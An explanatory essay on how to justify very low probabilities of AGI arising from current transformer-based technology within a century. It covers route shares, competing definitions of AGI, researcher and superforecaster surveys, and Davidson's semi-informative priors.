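# Very low probability estimates for AGI from current technology within a century, and how to justify them

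## What does it mean to give a probability of AGI within a century from current technology?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. The best-known AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous quantity of writing, and much of the argument about AGI is over whether systems of this kind can achieve it. Some people put the chance at 1% or far less, even within a hundred years. Their claim is about one kind of technology, and it differs from the claims that AGI is unlikely soon or that it is unlikely within a century by any means. Someone who thinks no technology will produce AGI by 2126 must also think that today's technology won't, but someone who doubts today's technology may still expect another kind to produce AGI by then.

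### Transformers and scaling

The transformer, introduced by researchers at Google in 2017, is the neural network design behind today's language models. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, or weights, and a large model has many billions of them. A transformer language model cuts text into short pieces (tokens), turns each into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every token with the ones before it and mixes in information from the most relevant ones, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, a computer runs this calculation on existing text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then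 train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Scaling means doing more of the same, with more weights, more text and more computing power. Prediction error has fallen along a fairly smooth curve as developers have added these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counts this regularity among the inputs that give AI forecasts some real predictive value. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips to train GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

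### The probability of something that can happen only once

A probability of AGI within a century expresses a degree of belief, since there is no set of comparable centuries in which to count how often AGI arrived. In terms of bets, someone who gives AGI a 1% probability should value equally a ticket that pays out if AGI arrives and a ticket that pays the same prize if a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls produces the only red one.

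Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens against the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 1% is 1 to 99, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Odds show the differences between probabilities near zero more clearly. Going from 1% to 0.1% cuts the odds by a factor of about ten, even though it looks like rounding. To justify that change, a forecaster needs evidence that is about ten times as likely if AGI fails to arrive as if it arrives.

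A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of several hundred events, for example, about one in a hundred of them should happen. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because an event given 1% sometimes happens, and its failure to happen is almost no evidence that 1% was a better estimate than 5%. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

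### What counts as current technology

In the narrow sense, current technology means transformer-based language models, made larger and trained for longer with today's methods. In the broad sense, it means deep learning in general (learning with many-layered neural networks), including additions such as new forms of memory, learning after deployment, or tools. The broad sense includes the narrow one, so the probability of AGI must be at least as high in the broad sense.

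The two senses can differ widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. The same page links his own programme to V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA 2 is a deep network made up mostly of transformer layers. LeCun's doubt is therefore about current technology in the narrow sense, and the approach he favours still falls well within the broad sense.

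Forecasters need a rule for classifying hybrid systems, preferably one they state in advance. A workable rule is based on what has been added to the plain language model and whether a deep network still does the essential reasoning. A larger transformer trained for longer still fits the narrow sense of "current technology". A system fits only the broad sense if engineers add a searchable memory or a program that explores many candidate answers before picking one, or if the model keeps adjusting its weights after release. A system fits neither sense if hand-written logic or a yet-to-be-invented kind of learning does the reasoning and a transformer only puts the results into English.

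Tests of Astra show how much this distinction can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a best score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The same model's best score was 99.9% when OpenAI's own software also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Even the simpler set-up let Astra keep notes, so neither score measures a bare transformer. In another set-up, Astra could run code and wrote its own search programs, including a maze solver. The trained network produced these programs, but running them required an outside tool, so this result falls under the broad sense.

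Read strictly, the narrow sense excludes much of how people use the best models in late 2026. An estimate that uses this sense may be very low simply because hardly anyone is trying to build AGI with a language model alone.

### From the chance of AGI to the chance of AGI by one route

A route-specific estimate is the probability that AGI arrives by a given date through a given kind of technology. For current technology, it is the product of the probability that AGI arrives by that date from any source and the probability that current technology is the route, given that AGI arrives by then. This second probability can be called the "route share".

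The relation between them is easiest to see by counting. Take 1,000 equally likely futures and suppose that AGI arrives by 2126 in 600 of them, or 60%. Suppose also that in 5% of those 600, which is 30 futures, the first system to qualify runs on current technology. Then 30 futures out of 1,000, or 3%, contain AGI by this route. In general:

P(AGI by a date through current technology) = P(AGI by that date) × P(current technology is the route, given AGI by that date)

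With the numbers above, 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. The identity follows from the definition of conditional probability and requires no assumptions about AI. In this example, the probability of AGI by some other route is 57% and the probability of no AGI is 40%, so a person can give AGI from current technology a 3% chance and still think AGI is more likely than not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds a roughly similar view, without the numbers. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he doubts that language models will ever deliver the revolution their developers promised, but thinks that AGI could.

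We can also use the identity in reverse to work out what a very low estimate commits someone to. Someone who gives AGI by 2126 a 60% probability needs a route share of about 1.7% to reach a route-specific estimate of 1%, and about 0.17% to reach 0.1%. Someone who gives AGI only a 10% probability reaches the same 1% with a route share of 10%, which is a much less pessimistic view of transformers. These two people disagree about both the probability of AGI and the route share, so an argument that supports one person's estimate of 1% may not support the other's.

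A low route share may only mean that something better is likely to replace transformers first, not that transformers are incapable of AGI. Suppose transformers would have an even chance of reaching AGI by 2126 if researchers worked on nothing else, but some other design is 95% likely to get there before them. The route-specific estimate can then be no higher than 5%, even though transformers are quite promising. "Almost no chance if AI keeps to transformers" is a different claim because it excludes competing designs, and in this example it would be false. Arguments about what transformers cannot learn bear directly on this conditional claim. They also bear on the route-specific estimate, which depends on the competition as well.

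### How the definition of AGI moves the number

Both quantities in the identity depend on what counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues compare two answers from a single large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. The century in question ends in 2126, so the odds become even almost eighty years before the end under the first definition and ten years before it under the second.

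The definition of AGI could settle the question by itself, because in September 2026 two industry leaders said AGI had already arrived. At the briefing for Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. This was his personal opinion, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company does not officially call Astra AGI. That Sunday Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplied the chips, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", according to Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

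AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Their companies do have definitions, and Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives both. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Huang and Nvidia have asked for top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests across a range of fields. Exam results could establish that a system meets Nvidia's definition, but OpenAI's requires much more evidence because it calls for a comparison with human workers across most of the economy.

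Critics disputed the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he was very confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the question could not yet be answered because AGI has no stable definition. She also asked which humans OpenAI meant by its other formula, "generally smarter than humans", and with what tools. Marcus had objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that earlier announcements of the same kind confused benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he allowed that it was "sort of" here.

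If Astra is AGI, then current technology has already produced AGI, at least in the broad sense (the T in GPT stands for "transformer"), and the right probability is 100%. Anyone who gives an estimate of 1% must therefore be using a definition of AGI that Astra does not meet, and should state that definition.

Some definitions of AGI are looser than Brockman's. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality is separate from level of ability, so a system can be general without being very good, as the first large language models were, or superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator.

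Many stricter definitions of AGI depend on how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With OpenAI's memory software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, and by November 2026 ARC Prize's results list showed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at about 98% to 100%. The foundation still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small, closed and predictable in a way the world is not. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn better than a person after reading far less. His standard counts the training text, which a count of actions in a new game leaves out, so a transformer trained on most of the internet would fail however quickly it learned a new job. A forecaster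 who includes that standard in the definition of AGI gets a low route share with almost no further argument.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires AGI to have the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores models on human ability tests adapted from psychology, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, two years later, scored 57%. Long-term memory storage was among the worst gaps, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Because this definition requires breadth, a system can be far ahead of most people in mathematics and still fall short of AGI.

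Including physical skill in the definition makes AGI still harder to reach. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car, and most of the field narrowed it when robotics fell behind. Someone whose definition covers physical tasks as well as cognitive work is also forecasting progress in robotics, and may give a lower probability without being more pessimistic about transformers.

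LeCun would drop the term AGI altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". It argues that evolution fitted people to a limited range of tasks, and that they feel general because they cannot perceive what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

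They are probably right about the sliver, but a forecast doesn't need the word "general". It needs an event that people could recognise if it happened, such as "a machine that does nearly all the cognitive work people do", and that works however specialised people turn out to be. LeCun's own prediction about scaling up language models uses such a threshold, human-level AI.

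## Who gives very low estimates, and how do they compare with other forecasts?

Very low probabilities of AGI often come with early deadlines. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) gave "significantly less than a 1 in 1,000 chance" that anyone would develop AGI before the end of 2032, and added that the best guess might be below 1 in 10,000. Bouchard wrote the essay for the online forum of effective altruism, a movement in which many people expect AGI soon. A revision three weeks later gave less than 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, by the end of 2034. Since that period includes the years up to 2032, the revision also implies a chance below 0.02% for the earlier deadline, a fifth of the original upper limit.

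These numbers cover AGI by any route, although most of the essay is about only one route. Bouchard argues that today's systems learn far too slowly, that scaling cannot make up for it, and that nobody has reason to expect the missing science soon. A total this low depends heavily on the last claim, which is weaker over longer periods because a discovery that is unlikely within seven years may be quite likely within seventy. Bouchard does not extend the estimate to a century, and says the knowledge needed for AGI might come soon or might take "much longer than 100 years. Who knows?" Bouchard also uses a strict definition, in which general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data, so a system that did most jobs well but needed millions of examples of each would not count.

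In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043 by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions that they thought AGI would have to meet. They used a demanding definition of AGI: machines that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. They too counted every route to AGI, and they expect much higher odds at later dates.

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its probabilities of AGI, which were 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Csaba Veres replied that both were far too high and that the right figures were closer to zero, without saying how close. He pointed out that a neural network can write correct Python code without access to the rules that define the language. In his view, a network's fluent English is likewise no evidence that it has whatever produces language in people.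 He doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI, either alone or combined with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to explicit symbols. His doubt therefore covers current technology in the broad sense and many hybrid systems.

Of these three forecasts, his comes closest to a century-long estimate for current technology, but he undermined it by also writing that people are no better able than in 1960 to tell whether AGI is 10 or 500 years away. Someone who took that literally could give AGI by 2100 a probability well above zero. Spreading belief evenly over the dates from 2032 to 2522 would give about 14%, and spreading it evenly over the doublings of the wait (10 to 20 years, 20 to 40, and so on) would give a little over 50%.

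### Critics of language models who expect AGI

In early 2025, LeCun flatly rejected the idea that scaling up language models will produce AGI, and he set no time limit (AFP interview, reported in Fortune, 2025). That sounds like a probability near zero over any period. He is much more hopeful about AGI in general. Sarma and colleagues quote him in 2024 as expecting human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

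Other well-known critics hold the same two views. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, calls language models a dead end but has given a 25% chance that researchers will understand intelligence by 2030. Jeff Hawkins, who bases his approach on the cortex, has spoken of a few years, if all goes well. François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, said in 2025 that AGI might be about five years away. He proposes combining deep learning with program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that solves the task.

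Their agreement that language models are not enough is some evidence, because they approach the problem differently. But each has a rival approach to promote, and they disagree about what is missing. Chollet and LeCun would both keep deep networks in whatever comes next. If either is right, AGI will probably arrive through current technology in the broad sense, and his low opinion of scaled-up language models is a poor guide to the chance of that happening.

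Sarma and colleagues call people with such views "paradigm shift advocates". The more hopeful among them expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, after targeted improvements to deep learning. The more doubtful, including Marcus, expect deep learning to run into fundamental limits and put AGI in the 2050s or later, though the 2050s are still well within the century.

Their main opponents, whom Sarma and colleagues call "scaling maximalists", expect larger versions of today's systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s, with AI doing a growing share of the research. The standard example is Amodei, who heads Anthropic and whom Fortune quotes as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Scaling maximalists see no principled reason why the smooth fall in prediction error should stop at any particular model size. They also take the range of tasks models can do as a sign that training has produced something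 general. Their argument is weakest in moving from prediction error to general intelligence, since a smooth fall in error does not show how low the error must get to produce general intelligence.

Some people who sound sceptical about AGI doubt only its effects. Factories took decades to become more productive after adopting electricity, and an economist may expect AI to follow the same pattern. Someone could predict no major effect on jobs before 2045 and still believe that AGI will exist by 2030.

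### When 76% of researchers say "unlikely"

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the scientific society for AI research, polled its community about the route to AGI. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about a fifth from students and two thirds from people based at universities. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this result, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports it in its opening lines.

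People use "unlikely" for a wide range of probabilities. In its reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything up to 33%, "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" for anything up to 1%. If AAAI's respondents used the words in roughly this way, the 76% could include both a researcher who had 25% in mind and one who had 0.1% in mind.

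A made-up example shows how far the group could be from zero. Suppose that half of the 76% meant 20%, the other half meant 5%, and the remaining 24% of respondents meant 60% on average. The average over everyone is then:

0.38 × 0.20 + 0.38 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.60 ≈ 0.24

A poll in which about three quarters of the respondents answer "unlikely" is compatible with an average probability of 24%. Even if all the doubters meant exactly zero, the average would be above 1% unless the remaining 24% of respondents meant about 4% or less, which is hard to believe of people who declined to call the outcome unlikely. Averaging does give a confident minority a lot of influence, and the median respondent must be one of the doubters. But that person could have meant 20% or 2%, and the poll results don't show which.

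The question had no deadline, which supports the sceptics' case because an approach that is unlikely ever to work is also unlikely to work by 2126. But the question was about scaling up current approaches, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" while expecting a transformer with a new kind of memory to succeed.

AAAI also let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose AGI, not of all 475. The community may also lean towards older methods. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. If they are right, the first AGI may well fall outside even the broad sense of current technology, which would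 make the route share low. Despite such doubts about the route, the panel that wrote AAAI's report was hopeful about reaching AGI. In the chapter on embodied AI, it found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines that act in the world as well as people do.

AAAI published these poll results in March 2025, and developers have since replaced the models the respondents had in mind several times. The poll is good evidence that doubt about scaling was a mainstream view among researchers at the time, but it provides very little support for any particular probability estimate, especially one below 1%.

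### Forecasts of AGI by any route

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The medians a year earlier had been 2060 and 2164, so Sarma and colleagues calculate shifts of 13 and 48 years.

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions that are settled within a few years. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, two groups of them estimated the probability of AGI. One worked through the forecasting company Good Judgment, and the other took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which forecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity for months. The table compares their answers with other forecasts. Definitions of AGI differ between rows, and all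 rows cover AGI by any route.

| Forecaster | Year | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard | 2025 | AGI that learns quickly from little data | under 0.1% by end of 2032; under 0.02% by end of 2034 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AGI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Veres | 2022 | AGI | "closer to zero" than 20% by 2043 or 60% by 2100 |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | 2022 | AGI | 12% by 2043; 40% by 2070; 60% by 2100 |
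| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AGI | 1% by 2030; 21% by 2050; 75% by 2100 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | full automation of labour | 10% by 2037; 50% by 2116 |

Bouchard argues that the low estimate looks much less like an outlier next to those of AI experts and superforecasters, whose median dates fall after 2045. But a forecast with a late median can still give an early date a non-negligible probability. The AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, which is more than a hundred times Bouchard's ceiling for 2032. The XPT superforecasters were much closer to Bouchard, at 1% by 2030. They also gave 75% by 2100, so a very low probability for the next few years is compatible with a high one for the century.

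None of these groups estimated how likely current technology is to be the route to AGI if AGI arrives by 2100. But anyone who accepts the XPT figure and gives current technology a 1% chance of producing AGI by then must put this conditional probability at only about 1 in 75. That is a very confident judgement about which technology will succeed, and AAAI's poll does not come close to establishing it.

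Forecast dates for AGI have mostly moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median date went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. They caution that such a website needs criteria someone can check, and that its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. Forecasts based on computing power have also moved earlier. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model compared the computation used to train AI with estimates of the computation the brain does, and gave a median of about 2050. Analyses that update such models with newer trends give dates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computation vary by several orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can shift the forecast by decades.

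In a November 2025 forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted what share of a panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, so the 23% is not a probability that AGI, or anything like it, will exist by 2030.

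People who take a subject seriously are also more likely to answer surveys about it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) raises this concern about an older survey of expert opinion on AI, to which only 31% of those invited replied. The same effect could have shifted the later medians toward earlier arrival. It could hardly turn a true expert consensus of 1% by 2100 into 60% or 75%, particularly among superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their records on other subjects.

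### Refusing to give a probability

Some sceptics think all such estimates, including the low ones, are a mistake, partly because AGI may not be a single event. AI abilities are jagged, meaning that a system can write expert-level software and still fail at simple physical reasoning. If abilities stay jagged, no single scale measures the distance to AGI. Sarma and colleagues say that a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They reply that a definition requiring human-level performance at every task is still coherent, because machines either meet it or do not. The objection is stronger against people who claim to measure progress towards AGI than against those who give a probability for a well-defined threshold.

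Some skeptics raise a deeper objection to any forecast of technology over many decades. Fisher and Severini distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, from "skeptics", who do not. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but expect growth to level off. Strong skeptics reject long-range forecasting itself, or at least think nearer questions deserve the attention. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Margaret Boden among them and see similar doubts in the economist Daron Acemoglu, who chose to look no more than ten years ahead when estimating AI's economic effects.

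The record of past forecasts gives strong skeptics some support. The historian Henry Adams argued in the 1900s that technological progress would become almost vertical by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who has fitted levelling-off curves to many trends, expected internet use to settle at around 72% of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Both men fitted a simple curve to a long history, and Adams expected too much while Modis expected too little. These are only two cases, but they show that such a curve can easily mislead in either direction.

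If the objection is right, it counts against 0.1% as much as against 90%. Fisher and Severini stress how much people who call AGI inevitable would have to prove, but people who say that a whole family of technologies has almost no chance of producing AGI within a century have to prove about as much. Bouchard's essay shows how hard it is to combine uncertainty about when AGI will arrive with a very low estimate. Bouchard thinks that AGI will need to learn from video as well as language models learn from text, says that nobody knows when researchers will solve that problem, and would not object to people saying they have no idea when AGI will arrive. That uncertainty alone cannot justify a figure below 1 in 1,000, so Bouchard also claims that AGI by 2032 would require several other things that are close to impossible by then. An estimate for 2126 would need a new argument, because most of those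 obstacles concern what people can build or discover in the next few years.

People who decline to give a number still have to make practical decisions. A government that spends nothing on preparing for AGI is acting as if AGI were improbable, even if no official has stated a probability. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Someone who finds the evidence for AGI from current technology too thin for a single figure might instead give a range, such as "between 1% and 50%", and look for decisions that would turn out tolerably at both ends. This is a reasonable position, and many people who dislike the numbers hold something like it. Giving that range rules out 0.1%, but it does not amount to endorsing an estimate of 1%.

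## What does a hundred-year horizon do to the estimate?

A very small chance of AGI over a decade becomes a larger one over a century, and how much larger depends on how the yearly chance changes. The yearly chance is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If it stays constant at p, the probability of AGI within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is close to p × T when p is tiny. Bouchard's limit of 0.02% by the end of 2034 covers about nine years, so p is about 0.002% and the figure for a century is about 0.2%. On the same assumption, Bouchard's earlier limit of 0.1% over about seven years becomes 1.4% over a century, and the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for twenty years becomes 2%.

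None of these forecasters extrapolated in this way, and they had good reason not to, because short-term obstacles are weaker evidence about longer periods. An empty plot of land has almost no chance of holding a finished house next week, but multiplying that chance by 52 would underestimate the chance for next year. The XPT superforecasters clearly expected the yearly chance to rise, since they gave 1% by 2030 and 75% by 2100, while a constant rate would give about 9% by 2100. Their answers imply a yearly chance of roughly 0.1% until 2030, 1% from 2030 to 2050, and 2% in the second half of the century.

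Growth in research also raises the yearly chance of AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, cites a rise of 11.4% a year in peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades, a rate that doubles annual output about every six and a half years. If each year of one researcher's work has the same small chance of leading to AGI, the chance in a given calendar year rises with the number of researchers.

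Continued failure should lower the estimated yearly chance of AGI, because a long unsuccessful search is evidence that the problem is hard. Davidson thinks 1 in 300 is a reasonable yearly chance to start with, but not after 10,000 years of failed effort. Keeping the estimate constant whatever happens would require knowing exactly how hard AGI is, which nobody does.

### Estimating from the length of the search

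Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at a Dartmouth College workshop, and who has since learned only how much effort people have put into AI and that AGI has not arrived. He asks what this person should believe about AGI. He defines AGI strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

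Davidson starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace's answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if you had also seen two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failure to build AGI gives 64 failures, and the rule then gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. Davidson rejects this result because in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew that in 1956.

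His own version lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance. Call it 1/k. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n), at the setting Davidson prefers for how quickly failure should lower it. To find the chance over N more years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

(k − 1 + n)/(k + n) × (k + n)/(k + n + 1) × … × (k + n + N − 2)/(k + n + N − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (k − 1 + n)/(k − 1 + n + N) as the chance of failing throughout. The chance of success is the remainder:

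P(AGI in the next N years) = N/(k − 1 + n + N)

The table applies this formula to the century from 2026, with n = 70 and N = 100. For each value of k, it also shows how long someone using that value in 1956 would have expected the search to take to reach even odds of success.

| k | Years of effort for even odds, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2126 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 58% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% |
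| 300 | 299 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 2,999 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 1% |

The estimate falls below 1% only if k is above about 9,800, and below 0.1% only if k is above about 99,800. Someone who reaches 1% in this way must believe that an observer in 1956 should have expected the search to take nearly ten thousand years, which is longer than cities have existed.

Seventy years without AGI add surprisingly little support to the sceptic's case. (This assumes a stricter definition than Brockman's, under which AGI already exists.) At k = 300, they lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. At k = 10,000 they hardly change it, because someone who expected to wait millennia learns almost nothing from the first seventy years. Only people who started out very optimistic should lower their estimates a lot. Davidson likewise concludes that a probability much below 5% for AGI by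 2036 has to come mainly from a low starting estimate.

The search arguably began much earlier than 1956, because people have tried to save themselves work since ancient times. If every year counted equally, a start in 5000 BC would add almost seven thousand failures. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that period. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 are worth only about 140 to 220 modern years. Adding 200 failures at k = 300 lowers the figure for 2126 from 21% to 15%.

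### Choosing the starting estimate

The estimate now depends on k, which Davidson chooses by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to make or prove. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies a serious scientific field is trying to build. His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists past successes of research. Physicists had not discovered the electron at the start of 1895, and by 1970 they had a theory of every fundamental force except gravity. Sustained powered flight was impossible before 1900, and people landed on the moon in 1969. The examples took 78 years on average. A field that matched them would have a k between 50 and 100.

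Davidson admits that he picked everything on the list because it had succeeded. Partly to correct for this, he lowers the first-year chance of AGI to 1 in 300, which gives a 25% chance in the first hundred years of effort. He thinks anything below 3% for that century would be overconfident, and 3% corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1 in 3,000.

His other comparisons are weaker, as he says himself. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, but proving a theorem may be nothing like building AGI. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1 in 130. The method can also be checked by applying it to everything else that scientists are trying to build. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement on the effective altruism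 forum, said the same reasoning should apply to mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. If the method predicted that most such things would arrive within a decade or two, its estimates would be far too high. Davidson cites this worry in arguing for a first-year chance below 1 in 100.

He settles on a k between 100 and 1,000. These figures are mostly judgement, and he says one could reasonably differ from them by a factor of three or more. But a k of 9,800 is more than thirty times his central estimate and almost ten times his most pessimistic one. A sceptic can still defend it, perhaps by arguing that AGI is more like the elixir of life than powered flight. However, human brains exist, so general intelligence is at least physically possible, while nobody has ever seen an elixir of life.

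Davidson also repeats the calculation with trials other than years, counting each 1% increase in either the total years researchers have worked on AI or the most computation anyone has used to train a system. His central estimate for 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts researchers' work and 15% when he counts computation. The last two are higher because researchers' work and computation were growing unusually fast. Growth matters even more over longer periods. At k = 300, the chance of AGI within 150 years of 1956 is 33% if the number of researchers grows at a rate typical of American research, and 60% if it grows three times as fast until 2100 and then stops growing.

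Davidson averages over all three kinds of trial and allows some probability that AGI is impossible. He estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. The low end for 2100 already combines a k of 1,000, no weight on computation and an initial 20% chance that AGI is impossible. A forecaster would have to be about 95% sure today that AGI is impossible for that possibility alone to lower an estimate of 21% by 2126 to 1%.

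### Is research a series of draws?

Davidson's calculation treats each year as an independent trial with the same chance of success, and only the forecaster's estimate of that chance changes. But research builds on earlier research, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, whatever chance the calculation gives that year. Davidson discusses this objection at length in his reply to two reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. Robin Hanson, an economist, complained more generally in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them.

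Davidson's best reply is to try a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of AGI then starts near zero, climbs and slowly falls. He adjusts both models to give AGI the same chance in the first hundred years, and after about fifty years their yearly chances are within a factor of two of each other. They agree because the forecaster in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain, and there could be only one. The reply is convincing for a forecaster who doesn't know this, but a sceptic who can show that several hard steps remain has evidence the method leaves out and can justify a lower estimate.

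One of Davidson's examples shows how that evidence affects the estimate over a century. Suppose AGI needs five more achievements, that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others, and that none has been reached in 64 years of effort. Laplace's optimistic rule gives each achievement a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, which is close to Bouchard's estimate. By 2120 each has a 61% chance, and the chance of all five is 0.61^5, or about 8%. Extending the 0.03% to 2120 at a constant yearly chance would give about 0.2%, a fortieth of that.

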